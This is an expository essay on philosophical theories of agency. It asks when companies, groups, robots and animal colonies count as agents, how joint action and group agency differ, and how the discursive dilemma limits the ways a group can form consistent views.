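# When groups, institutions, environments and artefacts count as agents, and what makes them persist

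## What does it take to be an agent?

In philosophy and the sciences of behaviour, an agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to. A woman who dives off a cliff is acting, but one who slips off the edge is not, even though her body falls in much the same way. Adult human beings are the standard example, but people also say that a company broke its promise, that a state threatened its neighbour, or that a chess program attacked on the queen's side. Some of this talk is shorthand for what particular people did, some is metaphor, and some may be literally true. Telling these cases apart requires an account of what agents are. We also need an account of what makes an agent today the same one that acted years ago, because companies and states change their staff and rules, yet people still hold them responsible for what they did before.

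Four cases show how widely accounts of agency apply, because each has some of the features people look for in an agent but lacks others. An oil company plans, signs contracts and sometimes spills oil. A river valley floods, silts up and shapes the lives of everything in it. A thermostat switches the heating on when a room gets cold. Strangers on a beach work together to rescue a child from the water.

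Philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their model. Pacherie (2026) points out in *Agency* that this makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler agents. Two definitions are therefore useful, one of the minimum that acting requires and one of agents with something like beliefs and aims.

### The least an agent needs

The minimal definition comes from *Defining Agency* by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), who were unhappy with the definitions current in robotics and artificial intelligence. For instance, a well-known textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, but leaves "perceiving" and "acting" unexplained. Barandiaran and colleagues start instead from a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some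 environment, and derive three conditions from this description.

Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to be distinct from its surroundings, a condition they call individuality. Gas in a container fails this condition because only the container holds it together. A desk with its lamp and papers fails because these things form a unit only for somebody who finds it useful to call them a workplace. Even a clock, whose parts interlock, has its boundary as a clock only because people want to know the time. If every agent's boundary depended on an observer in this way, the observer, also an agent, would need a further observer, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings, as a living cell does when it builds its own membrane, and they ground this ability in self-maintenance. The regress does show that some agents must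 make their own boundaries. It is less clear that it shows this of all agents, since one observer who needs no other is enough to stop the regress.

An agent must also be the source of at least some of its exchanges with the environment, a condition called interactional asymmetry. A bacterium that swims towards food drives its own movement, whereas a cell that takes in water by passive osmosis does nothing to steer the process. A cold kitten gets what it needs when its mother warms it, but the mother is the source of that exchange.

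What "being the source" consists in is the hard part. Perhaps the agent supplies the energy? A gliding bird supplies almost none, and lets the wind carry it where it is going. Perhaps changes in the agent regularly come before changes in the environment? Apart from a split second at the top of the cliff, a statistician would struggle to tell the diver from the woman who slipped. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for something weaker than causation, which one can write, with their notation slightly simplified, as follows:

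dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), during an interval T, where p is part of Q

Here S is the state of the system, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The equations for S and E have the same form, so the asymmetry between system and environment comes from p, the part of Q that the system can alter for a while and that the environment typically does not. When the diver pushes off, she changes the conditions of her interaction with the environment, from standing on rock to falling freely. The same push in the middle of a field would give her a small hop, so what a movement achieves also depends on the rest of Q. Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable. This is a real problem for a theory meant to identify agents without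 relying on an observer.

The remaining condition is normativity, which means that an agent's actions can succeed or fail. A person with Parkinson's disease is a distinct individual and the source of her tremors, but the tremors are not her actions because they serve no goal of hers. A bacterium that swims away from its food has failed at something, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. Barandiaran and colleagues add that the norm must be the system's own, so a machine that optimises a function somebody else fixed is not a model of agency.

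On this strict reading, the thermostat is not an agent, since whoever turns the dial sets the norm. The river valley doesn't seem to be one either. The ridges give it a boundary of sorts, but a river that runs dry has not failed at anything, even if the trout die. The company is harder to classify. It can certainly fail, but people disagree about whether it fails by its own standard or by its owners'. The definition leaves open the possibility that a company is an agent, because Barandiaran and colleagues treat life as sufficient but not necessary for agency, and they expressly allow that the processes that make up an agent might be social habits instead of chemical reactions.

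### Agents with beliefs and goals

The richer definition comes from Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose 2011 book on group agency is a reference point for much of the later debate. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List defines an intentional agent as something that has states that represent how things are, states that specify how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its environment on the basis of both. For example, a man believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes to the kitchen. Beliefs and desires are defined here by their function, so any state that functions as a belief is one, whether it is in a brain, a circuit or the minutes of a committee.

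List and Pettit use the example of a robot that stands on a table top and sets fallen objects upright. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes the robot scanning the surface for glasses, cups and bottles. When one lies on its side, the robot has to register its size, shape and position, then roll over to it, grip it and lift it. The robot can fail in representation, by misjudging where a bottle is in bad lighting, or in execution, by knocking a cup off the edge while trying to right it. Describing these as failures makes sense only if the robot represents the table and has a goal for the objects on it.

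Pettit contrasts the robot with a sunflower, which turns reliably towards the sun but is not, he thinks, an agent. The sunflower adjusts to only one kind of change, the angle of the light, while the robot adjusts to many. Pettit leaves it to intuition how much variety a system must handle to count as an agent, which matters for devices only slightly more flexible than a sunflower. He looks for the same flexibility in groups. A company has standing procedures for working out what to do when circumstances change, whereas the strangers on the beach, as a group, have only a plan for rescuing this particular child.

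A system can meet the intentional definition of agency without meeting the strict conditions that a bacterium passes. The robot has representations, a goal and the means to act on them, but it fails the strict conditions because engineers put it together and gave it the goal. The bacterium, meanwhile, may represent nothing at all. Both camps accept the thinner idea with which Barandiaran and colleagues began, that an agent is a system distinct from its surroundings that itself acts according to goals or norms. This is agency in the minimal sense. The camps disagree about whether the boundary and the goals must come from within the system. An intentional agent has representations and goals on which it can act, and a group agent is a group that is itself an intentional agent, in addition to its members.

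### Being an agent and being usefully described as one

We can't observe a company's beliefs directly, so the best-known test for intentional agency is based on prediction. In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, one treats a system as having beliefs and desires, works out what it would be rational to do given those, and predicts that the system will do it. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way. The strategy doesn't help us predict a volcano, the atmosphere or a river valley. For these, it is better to take what he calls the physical stance, which explains by natural laws and mechanisms. A company seems to pass the test, since economists routinely model firms as rational pursuers of profit. Theorists of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union in much the same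 way during the Cold War.

On Dennett's wording, a system is an agent if its behaviour can be predicted by treating it as having beliefs and goals, and nothing further is required. A critic will reply that this shows only that the description is useful, which depends on who is using it. We can predict a thermostat by saying it "believes" the room is cold, and the usual reason for not calling it an agent is that its mechanism explains its behaviour more simply. By the same reasoning, a physicist who could calculate the path of every particle in a company's offices would have no use for the company's goals, yet it would be odd if the company stopped being an agent for that reason.

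List tries to close the gap by asking for more than usefulness. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields because they cannot explain certain phenomena without them. List argues that if social scientists likewise cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, we have a provisional justification for thinking that they are agents. He calls it provisional because better theories may come along. The argument depends on whether the explanations really are indispensable, which is partly an empirical matter and could turn out differently for a ministry and a football club.

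Barandiaran and colleagues instead look at how a system is organised, which they hold is a stronger basis for calling it an agent than behaviour alone. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, goes further and treats agency as a distinct form of causation that arises in self-maintaining systems, from the simplest protocells to human beings. McGann (2014), in *Situated Agency*, argues that agency is either an essential characteristic of certain systems or purely a term that people ascribe. A middle position seems safest. If treating something as an agent predicts its behaviour well across many situations, that is good evidence that it has states that function as beliefs and goals. Such evidence can mislead, though, and the definition of an agent specifies what it is evidence for.

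### Conscience, rights and feeling

An agent need not be a moral agent. The robot on the table will set a cup of scalding tea upright whether or not a child's hand is in the way. A moral agent can recognise reasons of right and wrong and act on them, and List treats this as a further and more demanding achievement than having goals. Carol Rovane's view, as summarised in Shussett's encyclopedia entry *Group Agency* (2024), is that a true group agent must be capable of self-criticism, so that it makes sense to ask it why it did what it did. This is plausibly a requirement for responsibility, but requiring it for agency in general would apparently exclude cats and dogs.

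Legal personality is different again, because lawmakers confer it. Whoever has it can own property, sue and owe damages. A legislature could make the river valley a legal person, with human guardians to speak for it in court, without changing how the river flows. A walking club with a committee and a rule book might be a group agent but have no legal standing. Agency also doesn't settle which rights a legal person should have. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, recalls his and Pettit's view that an oil company should be held responsible for its spills but have only those rights that serve individual people. The United States Supreme Court, in *Citizens United*, gave certain corporations some of the free-speech rights of citizens, and critics, including President Obama, thought the decision had damaged democracy.

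Consciousness is the most contested of these additions, partly because the word has two meanings. One is awareness, which means holding information and being able to use and report it. List readily accepts that groups can be conscious in this sense. For example, FBI investigators may pool what they know so that the bureau is aware of a suspect. The other meaning is experience, such as seeing red or having a headache, which requires that there is something it is like to be you. If every agent had experiences, simple robots and perhaps thermostats would have them, which few people would accept. In a study that List cites, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2007) found that people were much less willing to attribute conscious states to groups than intentions that involved no conscious feeling. A later study suggests that this intuition varies with culture, so it gives the argument little support.

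List's case that group agents lack experience draws on integrated information theory, a disputed theory by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators, which ties a system's level of experience to how strongly its parts depend on one another. To measure this, one divides the parts into two sets, A and B, puts B in a random state, and works out how uncertain A's next state becomes given its present one. One then swaps the sets and adds the two results. The division with the lowest sum, relative to the size of its smaller set, determines the system's score, Φ. List expects a company or a state to have a low Φ because its departments run largely by themselves, the rest of the board would carry on fairly well if some members began to vote at random, and most of the information processing happens inside people's heads. The theory also has an exclusion postulate, which says that only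 the level with the highest Φ has experience, and that level is presumably the individual brain. Eric Schwitzgebel, who argued in 2015 that the United States is probably conscious if materialism is true, rejects the postulate and thinks the country is highly integrated. *What it might be like to be a group agent*, a reply to List, argues that he rejects group experience too quickly, because groups could in principle reach the necessary integration. List grants that a science-fiction group might, and his estimates of Φ are not based on any calculation. Even if the theory is false, a group could still be an agent without having experience, because List's definition of an agent doesn't mention it.

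### The same agent later

Blaming an agent for a past act, or holding it to an old debt, assumes that it is still the same agent, and "same" can mean two things. Two new coins from one mint are qualitatively identical, meaning that they share all their qualities, but they are numerically two. A woman at seventy differs in nearly every quality from the girl she was at seven, but she is numerically the same person. To persist is to be numerically the same thing at different times, whatever else has changed.

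Past acts go with numerical identity. Suppose that an oil company fouled a coast thirty years ago, and that since then every employee has left, the directors have rewritten the rules and the name on the building is new. If the present company is numerically the one that caused the spill, then it caused the spill, however little it resembles its former self. A rival with the same size, rules and habits did not, however close the likeness. A court can make a buyer pay the polluter's bills, but a bill can change hands and a past deed cannot. (Persistence is not sufficient for blame, of course. The company must also have been a moral agent when it acted.)

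Plans and promises need persistence just as much. Pettit counts the capacity to make and honour commitments among the elements of group agency, and he expects a group agent to be able to revise its attitudes reliably while its personnel changes. On List and Pettit's view, as Shussett reports it, a mere collection of people becomes a different collection as soon as one member goes, while an organised group can survive the loss. If one of the strangers on the beach is replaced, there is a different set of strangers. The oil company hires and dismisses people every week, and people still regard it as the same company. But knowing that the company of thirty years ago was an agent, and that today's company is one, is not enough to know whether they are the same agent.

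## When do people acting together form a further agent?

When we ask whether a company is still the agent it was thirty years ago, we assume that it was an agent then, in addition to the people who worked there. But people often do things together without forming a further agent. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) shows where acting together begins. You and I each intend to visit the Taj Mahal tomorrow, and each of us knows about the other's plan, but we don't intend to visit it together. A joint visit would be a joint action, in which several agents act together on shared intentions.

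Philosophers disagree about what makes an intention shared. Most accept that sharing an intention requires more than separate intentions that everyone knows about. Most also accept that each person's intentions are their own, because there is no extra mind beyond those of the participants. The main accounts of joint action are meant to fit both ideas.

### What makes an action joint

Michael Bratman starts with the planning that people do on their own. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, he argues that our capacity to organise our own activities over time, with some additions, is enough for acting together on a small scale. Suppose that Alice and Bill are going to paint a house. On Bratman's account, they share an intention to paint it if three conditions hold:

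1. Alice intends that they paint the house, and Bill intends this too.
2. Each intends that they paint it in accordance with and because of both these intentions, and through subplans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Condition 2 makes the intentions interlock. Alice intends the house to get painted partly through Bill's own intention, so forcing him to hold a brush would not fulfil hers. Their subplans are their plans for how to paint the house, and these mesh if both can be carried out together. If Alice wants the house red all over and Bill wants it blue, their subplans clash. If she wants cheap paint and he wants paint from a particular shop, their subplans mesh as long as the shop sells cheap paint.

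Critics ask how Alice can intend something that is partly up to Bill. Bratman replies that she can often predict that he will form the matching intention, and that once he does, each of them has partly settled the matter. A harder objection to answer is that the account is circular. If "that we paint the house" already means painting it cooperatively, Bratman has assumed what he set out to explain. He can answer that the cooperation comes from the way each adjusts to the other's plans and actions, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy this may not help, because such adjustment may itself presuppose cooperation. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Shared Agency* points out that how much the circularity matters depends on the aim. A definition meant for someone who lacks the concept of acting together cannot use that concept. But if the aim is to show that joint action consists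 only of individuals and their attitudes, it may not matter that those individuals already have the concept.

John Searle rejects attempts to build shared intentions out of individual ones. When it starts raining in a park, picnickers all run to the same shelter, and each thinks "I am running to the shelter." A dance troupe might make exactly the same movements as part of a routine, but each dancer thinks "we are doing this" and works out her own steps from that. Searle calls this a we-intention and treats it as basic, but he locates it entirely inside individual heads, so even a brain in a vat could have one. A person could therefore we-intend with partners who do not exist. According to *Beyond the Big Four and the Big Five*, Searle later required each participant to have beliefs about what the others intend to contribute. Those beliefs can be false, so a deluded dancer could apparently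 still meet the requirement.

In Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller's more detailed 1988 account, a person we-intends an action if she intends to do her part, believes that the others will do theirs, and believes that they all believe the action is possible. Searle objected with the case of business-school graduates who each pursue their own profit, believing that this serves humanity and that their classmates will do the same. They seem to meet the conditions, yet they aren't serving humanity together unless they have made a pact to do so. Tuomela could exclude them by requiring "her part" to mean a part in a joint project, but then the definition is circular again. He accepts that his analysis explains what acting together consists in without building it from simpler pieces.

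Tuomela's later work relies on a distinction between the I-mode and the we-mode. A singer who rehearses with her choir to improve her own voice has her goal in the I-mode, as a private person. If she rehearses as a member, bound by what the choir has collectively accepted, her goal is in the we-mode. Tuomela also holds that one person can have a we-intention only if the others have matching ones, so Searle's brain in a vat could not have one.

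Margaret Gilbert explains shared intention through what the parties owe each other. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gina asks Harry whether they should go to the library that afternoon, and Harry says "Sure." Gina can now tell someone else that the two of them intend to go. On Gilbert's account, they have made a joint commitment, which neither can cancel alone. Each owes it to the other to act accordingly and can complain if the other doesn't. People jointly committed to doing something "as a body" form what Gilbert calls a plural subject.

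If Gina and Harry both privately lose interest before lunch, Gilbert's view implies that they still share the intention until one of them says something. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, sees the appeal of this but thinks that a binding commitment survives, not an intention. That seems right, and it fits Bratman's objection that obligations normally result from acting together but aren't part of what acting together is. Gilbert's rule about cancelling is also hard to accept in casual cases, since two colleagues who fall into step on the way to a lecture hall don't need each other's permission to stop walking together. Her view is also circular, since making an agreement already looks like something that two people do together.

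### What the rescuers lack

Meeting the conditions in any of these accounts is not by itself enough to make the participants a group agent. Bratman says that a shared intention is not the intention of a collective agent, and Tuomela thinks that groups are agents only metaphorically. Gilbert's plural subject comes closest, but two people can form one just by agreeing on a plan for a single afternoon, as Gina and Harry do when he says "Sure."

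People can even have beliefs and desires jointly without forming an agent. Roelofs argues that people have a belief or desire jointly when each of them has it and they tend to form joint intentions because of it. Sharing an aim isn't enough. Five friends may all want to go to a bar together but all stay at home because none knows the others want to go. People may also be unable to agree on who does what, or each may hope that somebody else will do the work. When people can overcome these obstacles, we can explain what they do by what they jointly want and believe. Roelofs calls such groups "quasi-agential" because they resemble agents in some ways without meeting the full conditions.

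The beach case, in which strangers form a chain into the water to reach a drowning child, shows most clearly what they still lack. Pettit, who drew the distinction between joint and group agency in a 2006 paper with David Schweikard, explains how the strangers come to act together intentionally. Everyone can see that the child is in danger and that the others want to save it, nobody can or will do it alone, and one plan stands out. Anyone who starts on that plan can count on enough others joining in. But according to Pettit, nothing about the group settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if the strangers had been hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. We could only guess what plan such helpful individuals would have chosen.

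Facts about the individuals might still settle what the group would have done. Perhaps one of them is a sailor who would have taken charge of the raft, and the rest would have followed. Pettit can accept this, because it is a fact about the sailor and his neighbours, not about how the group makes plans. A volunteer lifeboat crew also exists only to rescue people, but it has a commander, a drill for launching in bad weather, and a rule about who takes over if the commander is ill. These arrangements do much to determine what the crew would do about a child on a sandbank, and they would still do so if half the volunteers were replaced.

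The strangers lack what Pettit calls a "plan for making plans". A club or a company has one in its standing procedures, so there is a fact, though it may be vague, about what it would do in other situations that those procedures can handle. This makes group agency a matter of degree in borderline cases. Strangers who rescued swimmers from the same beach every weekend would eventually develop habits and a leader, and would become an agent gradually rather than on a particular day.

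Peter French had described something similar in 1979, which he called a corporation's internal decision structure. It sets out the positions in the company, who has authority over whom, and how decisions are made, and it includes rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. A manager's purchase of a warehouse counts as the company's if the board approved it under company policy, but not if she uses her own savings, even if she hopes to rent the warehouse to the company. Pettit notes that the organisational structure he and List require of a group agent corresponds broadly to French's idea, but he adds that the procedures must keep working across varied situations.

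Bratman has since tried to extend his account to institutions. *Shared and Institutional Agency* (Roth 2023), a review of Bratman's book of the same name, describes how he combines shared planning with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's account of social rules. Bratman's institutions consist of social rules of procedure, which are policies that many of the members share. These policies would supply the missing plan for making plans while adding only further attitudes and relations to the individuals. But as Frank Hindriks explains in *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism* (2023), Bratman allows the resulting agents only a limited range of mental states and thinks that they can act literally for no reason. Pettit, by contrast, expects a group agent to have a connected web of attitudes, and forming one takes more than counting members' votes.

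### Going along with the group

Ant and bee colonies also pursue goals as their nest sites, food sources and enemies change. Pettit counts a colony as an agent, even though he regards each ant as an agent too. The ants contribute mechanically, much as cells do in a body. Flocks of birds may work similarly. If each bird tends to move towards food and stay within a certain distance of its neighbours, the flock will forage without any bird aiming for the flock to do so.

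Pettit thinks human beings cannot form group agents like this, because we treat whatever we do for a group as our own action and not as a reflex, something others can blame us for or ask us to justify. He concludes that a human group agent depends on its members' acquiescence. Each member does what the organisation requires of her and accepts that others will do what it requires of them. A shareholder acquiesces at the annual meeting and a worker on the shop floor, and neither needs to understand very well how the whole company works.

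This acquiescence must be intentional, but only in a weak sense. A climber who knows that a mountain is dangerous and climbs it anyway puts her health at risk intentionally, even though she doesn't want to risk it. Similarly, a cleaner who works only for her wages acquiesces intentionally if she foresees that her work will help to keep the company going. If she had no idea of this, Pettit would probably not count her as a member. His argument therefore allows that people can serve a group's ends unknowingly. A courier who delivers parcels for a smuggling ring, thinking that they contain books, serves the ring's ends without being a member.

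The cleaner doesn't have to acquiesce voluntarily, either. Pettit distinguishes two senses of "voluntary". An act is voluntary in the stronger sense if the person had an acceptable alternative, and in the weaker sense if she did it willingly. In Pettit's example, a man who is ordered at gunpoint to torture someone and enjoys it acts voluntarily only in the weaker sense. A worker who would otherwise starve has no acceptable alternative to taking a job. She may take it gladly if the terms are generous, or bitterly if they are exploitative. In both cases she knows what she is doing and helps to constitute the company.

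This requirement is much weaker than Bratman's shared intention, since the bitter worker doesn't have to intend that she and the directors make a profit together. A company can therefore be a group agent even if many of its members don't share its aims. The strangers on the beach don't form a group agent, even though they all want the child saved.

### Could individuals do all the work?

Kirk Ludwig thinks that talk of group action never requires a group agent. Ludwig, in *The Ontology of Collective Action*, begins with the sentence "We built a boat", which has two readings. It may mean that each of us built a boat, or that we built one together. Ludwig explains the difference by treating action verbs as introducing events. Slightly simplified, the two readings are:

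If we act separately, each of us is the only agent of a boat-building event.

"We built a boat together" means that there was an event of building a boat, and that each of us, and nobody else, was an agent of it.

The two readings differ mainly in the order of "for each person" and "there is an event", which is (∀x)(∃e) in one and (∃e)(∀x) in the other. In both, only individual people stand in the agent's place, so the group, though it exists, does not do the building.

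People can be joint agents of an event in this sense without intending to act together. Two people who each flip a switch, without knowing of each other, may together set off an alarm, and humanity is poisoning the environment, though nobody intends to. Ludwig accepts both as collective actions, though they are not joint actions in the narrower sense that requires shared intentions.

Institutions look like a harder case because they seem to act across generations. The United States Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in 1896 and reversed itself in 1954, when none of the 1896 justices was still serving. Ludwig takes "the Supreme Court" to describe the group of everyone who ever serves on it, and treats serving as relative to a time. The justices serving in 1896 were then the agents of the first ruling, and those serving in 1954 were the agents of the second, so no single agent has to be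 present on both occasions. As it stands, though, the analysis makes every serving justice an agent of the ruling. In 1896 that includes Justice Harlan, whose dissent may still count as taking part in the procedure, and Justice Brewer, who took no part in the case.

A strike suits Ludwig's approach better. Stoutland (2008) complains that philosophers of joint action favour examples such as painting a house, which people could also do alone, and that this biases them towards individualism. Nobody can hold a strike of the usual kind alone. Ludwig discusses a similar case, in which a faculty convenes. Convening requires several people who each intend to meet the others, but all the agents are still individuals. Likewise, a walkout is a strike because many workers stop work, each intending to do so with the rest in support of a demand. If a few stay at their machines, we can restrict the claim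 to those who walked out. We don't seem to need a further agent to explain a spontaneous walkout.

Suppose a director signs a contract for her company while the cleaner is on holiday. The company signed, but the cleaner apparently did nothing. Ludwig holds that such cases are not counterexamples once we understand what authorising a spokesperson involves. His general account suggests a possible explanation, because a person can be an agent of an event by doing something that partly constitutes it, as a chess player's opening move partly constitutes the game. The director's signature binds the company only because people accept an arrangement that gives it that effect, so perhaps everyone who upholds the arrangement contributes to the signing. But judges and the other firm's lawyers also uphold it, and they aren't members of the company. A cleaner who started last week, on the other hand,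 has had little time to uphold it. Ludwig needs a notion of authorising that includes the new cleaner but excludes the judges and lawyers, and it is hard to see how to state one without relying on the company's own membership rules.

Even if he can, Ludwig's analysis answers a narrower question than Pettit's. He says he is asking whether the truth of sentences about group action requires group agents, not whether some groups are in fact agents. His further claim that only individuals are agents doesn't follow from the grammar alone. Pettit argues from how a company is disposed to behave. If the supplier named in the contract went bankrupt, the company's procedures would determine who looked for another and what terms they could accept, even if the director who signed had left. Ludwig can reply that individuals would carry out every step. Whether we also need to count the company as an agent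 then depends on whether doing so explains something that a list of those steps would miss.

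## How can a group hold views of its own?

A group that makes plans needs some view of its situation to base them on. It can adopt whatever view most of its members hold, which works well enough for a single yes-or-no question. When several questions are connected, however, majority voting can give the group a set of views that no sensible person would hold, even if each member's views are reasonable.

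### The discursive dilemma

Suppose that A, B and C vote on two claims, p and q, and then on the combined claim "p and q":

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each member's views are consistent. A rejects the combined claim because she rejects q, and C rejects it because he rejects p. But if the group follows the majority on each claim, it accepts p, accepts q, and denies that both are true. This can happen because A and B are the majority for p, B and C are the majority for q, and only B belongs to both majorities.

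The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this pattern in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) retell one of Kornhauser and Sager's examples in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. Three judges decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he breached it. If the judges vote on liability, he wins by two to one. If they vote on the two issues and apply the law to the results, he loses, although two of the three judges think he should win.

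The problem also arises when the grounds for a conclusion are joined by "or". Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) uses another of their cases, in which an appellant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced him to confess. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two of the three judges therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it.

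Majority votes taken months apart can also conflict. A political party might decide by majority in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September to leave all other spending alone. Unless it is willing to borrow, it can't do all three. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow the majority on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can keep its views consistent and sometimes overrule the majority.

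### Why a better voting rule won't help

Perhaps the fault lies with majority voting, and some other rule would do better. A judgment aggregation rule is any rule that turns members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into the group's judgments. List and Pettit show that no such rule can meet six conditions, all of which look reasonable. Three of them concern how the rule treats the members' judgments:

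1. Universal domain: the rule must give a result for every possible combination of members' judgments, as long as each member's own judgments are rational.
2. Anonymity: it must not matter who holds which views. If A and C exchanged all their judgments, the group's judgments would stay the same.
3. Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim must depend only on which members accept that claim, and in the same way for every claim. If the members who accept p are exactly those who accept q, the group must accept both or neither.

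The other three conditions concern the group's resulting judgments. They must be complete, meaning that for every claim on the agenda, the group accepts either the claim or its negation. They must be consistent, so the group never accepts both. And they must be deductively closed, meaning that the group accepts every claim on the agenda that follows logically from the claims it accepts.

Consistency in this sense is a weak requirement. A group can accept p, q and "not both p and q" without accepting any claim together with its negation. But deductive closure also requires the group to accept "p and q", and it then accepts both that claim and its negation.

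The theorem applies to any group of at least two people whose agenda includes p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". For a group of three, the votes of A, B and C are enough to prove it.

Systematicity and anonymity together imply that whether the group accepts a claim depends only on how many members accept it. Universal domain requires the rule to give a result for the votes in the table. One member (B) accepts "p and q", and two (A and C) accept its negation. Completeness requires the group to accept at least one of these claims, and consistency forbids it from accepting both. So the group either accepts claims with two supporters and not those with one, or does the reverse.

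The group must either accept claims with two supporters, or accept claims with one supporter but not those with two. In the first case, it accepts p, q and "not both p and q". Deductive closure then requires it to accept "p and q" too, so it contradicts itself. In the second case, it accepts "p and q", which entails p, but does not accept p, so its judgments are not deductively closed.

We can extend the proof to five members by adding one who accepts both p and q and one who rejects both. This gives each of the four claims exactly one more supporter, so the same argument works with two and three supporters in place of one and two. Adding more such pairs extends the proof to every larger odd number. If the number of members is even, they may split equally between "p and q" and its negation. The group must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which leaves its judgments incomplete.

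A group would still face the problem if it required a two-thirds majority or unanimity, or even sided with the minority, because these rules also treat all members and all claims alike. Pettit reports that later theorems extend the problem to roughly any procedure that settles the group's view on each issue from the members' views on that issue. A group that wants to avoid it must therefore give up one of the conditions. Systematicity is the easiest to doubt, because a court's verdict is supposed to follow from its other findings, and there seems to be no reason to decide it by the same method.

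### The ways out

Premise-based voting gives up systematicity. The members vote only on certain claims, the premises, and the group accepts whatever follows from the results. The court would find that there was a contract and a breach, and so hold the defendant liable. This works only if the members agree on which claims are the premises, and List and Pettit point out that they may not. A judge whose firmest belief about the case is that the defendant isn't liable might reason backwards and conclude that there was no contract or no breach.

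In conclusion-based voting, the judges reason separately and vote only on liability, so the defendant is found not liable. This gives up completeness, because the court has a verdict but no view on whether there was a contract or a breach. It also gives up systematicity, because votes on those issues no longer count. The choice between the two methods also matters outside courts. Pettit argues in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* that the ideal of deliberative democracy is ambiguous between them. People could debate the premises and then vote on the conclusion, or vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow.

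Dictatorship gives up anonymity. If the group adopts B's judgments whatever the others think, its views will be as rational as hers. A milder version lets one person or a small board decide only when the majorities conflict, which gives up systematicity as well. List and Pettit think many companies implicitly work in a similar way. The directors keep the company's views consistent, but shareholders can revolt against them.

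Giving up universal domain helps if the members' opinions happen to fit a certain pattern. Suppose we can arrange an odd number of members from left to right so that, for every claim, all its supporters stand on one side of all its opponents. The person in the middle is then in the majority on every claim, so the majority's views are hers and are as consistent as she is. We can't arrange A, B and C in this way. B would have to stand in the middle to fit the votes on p and on q, but at one end to fit the vote on "p and q", which only she accepts. Discussion might make such an arrangement possible, but it isn't guaranteed to.

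A group can also give up completeness by accepting only claims with very strong support. If there are k claims to vote on, counting each claim and its negation as one, requiring a majority of more than (k − 1)/k prevents contradictions. Each claim the group accepts then has fewer than 1/k of the members against it, so the opponents of all these claims together can't make up the whole group. At least one member must therefore accept everything the group accepts, and since her views are consistent, so are the group's. But this rule can leave a group with no views at all. With three claims, support must exceed two thirds, so A, B and C would have to be unanimous and would form no view on anything in the table.

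Pettit describes what he calls the easiest fix, a "straw-vote" procedure with five steps:

1. The members vote on each issue as it arises.
2. They check whether the result is consistent with earlier results.
3. If it is, they adopt it, at least provisionally.
4. If it isn't, they identify the smallest set of results that conflict.
5. They resolve the conflict by rejecting one or more of these results.

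A, B and C would accept p, then q, and then find that their vote against "p and q" is inconsistent with those two votes. They could keep that vote and give up p or q, or reverse it and keep both. If nobody will give way, the procedure fails and the group may have to dissolve. A larger group might have a committee check for consistency, or have it work out the consistent combinations and let the members choose between them.

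The straw-vote procedure also gives up systematicity. The claims p, q and "not both p and q" have two supporters each, but the group can't accept all three. Unlike in premise-based voting, the original votes don't determine the result, so two groups whose members voted exactly as A, B and C did could end up with different views.

### A mind of its own

Any complete and consistent set of views on these claims must go against the majority at least once. A group can disagree with its members even more than this. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and are deciding whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to forgo it if the danger is serious, the guard would be effective and they can bear the loss of pay. One worker doubts that the guard would work, another doubts that the danger is serious, and the third can't bear the loss. So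 each of them opposes forgoing the pay rise. But each premise has two supporters, so premise-based voting commits the company to forgoing the rise against the wishes of all three members.

Pettit infers from cases like these that a group agent has to make up its mind as it goes along, and that the mind it forms is "a mind of its own". His reasons are that the group's view on an issue may differ from what most of its members think, and that when their votes conflict, the group has a choice about which consistent set of views to adopt.

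Pettit's argument supports the claim that we can't always learn a group's view on a question by asking the members what they think about it, but it doesn't show that the group thinks anything independently of its members. Once the three workers have chosen premise-based voting, their opinions about the danger, the guard and the money completely determine the outcome. In the straw-vote procedure, the members themselves discuss which result to reject, and Pettit says that they remain ultimately in charge.

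A group agent also has some beliefs it has never voted on. If a company accepts that a storm will close the port, and that its ship will be late if the port closes, we expect it to plan for a late ship. Pettit thinks we have to attribute such beliefs to groups to make sense of what they do, as we do with individual people.

### Speaking for the group

Members can act on the group's views only if they know what those views are. Pettit starts from a suggestion by the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes that a company of merchants or a whole commonwealth could form around a single spokesperson. This person decides what the group aims at and how it sees the world, updates both when necessary, and gives the members their tasks. She may direct things herself, or let routines run and step in if something goes wrong.

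When the authorised spokesperson announces that the merchants intend to open a trading post, her announcement makes it the company's intention, because the members have accepted that they will act as she directs when they act for the company. A journalist who writes the same thing is only reporting the intention, and may have the facts wrong.

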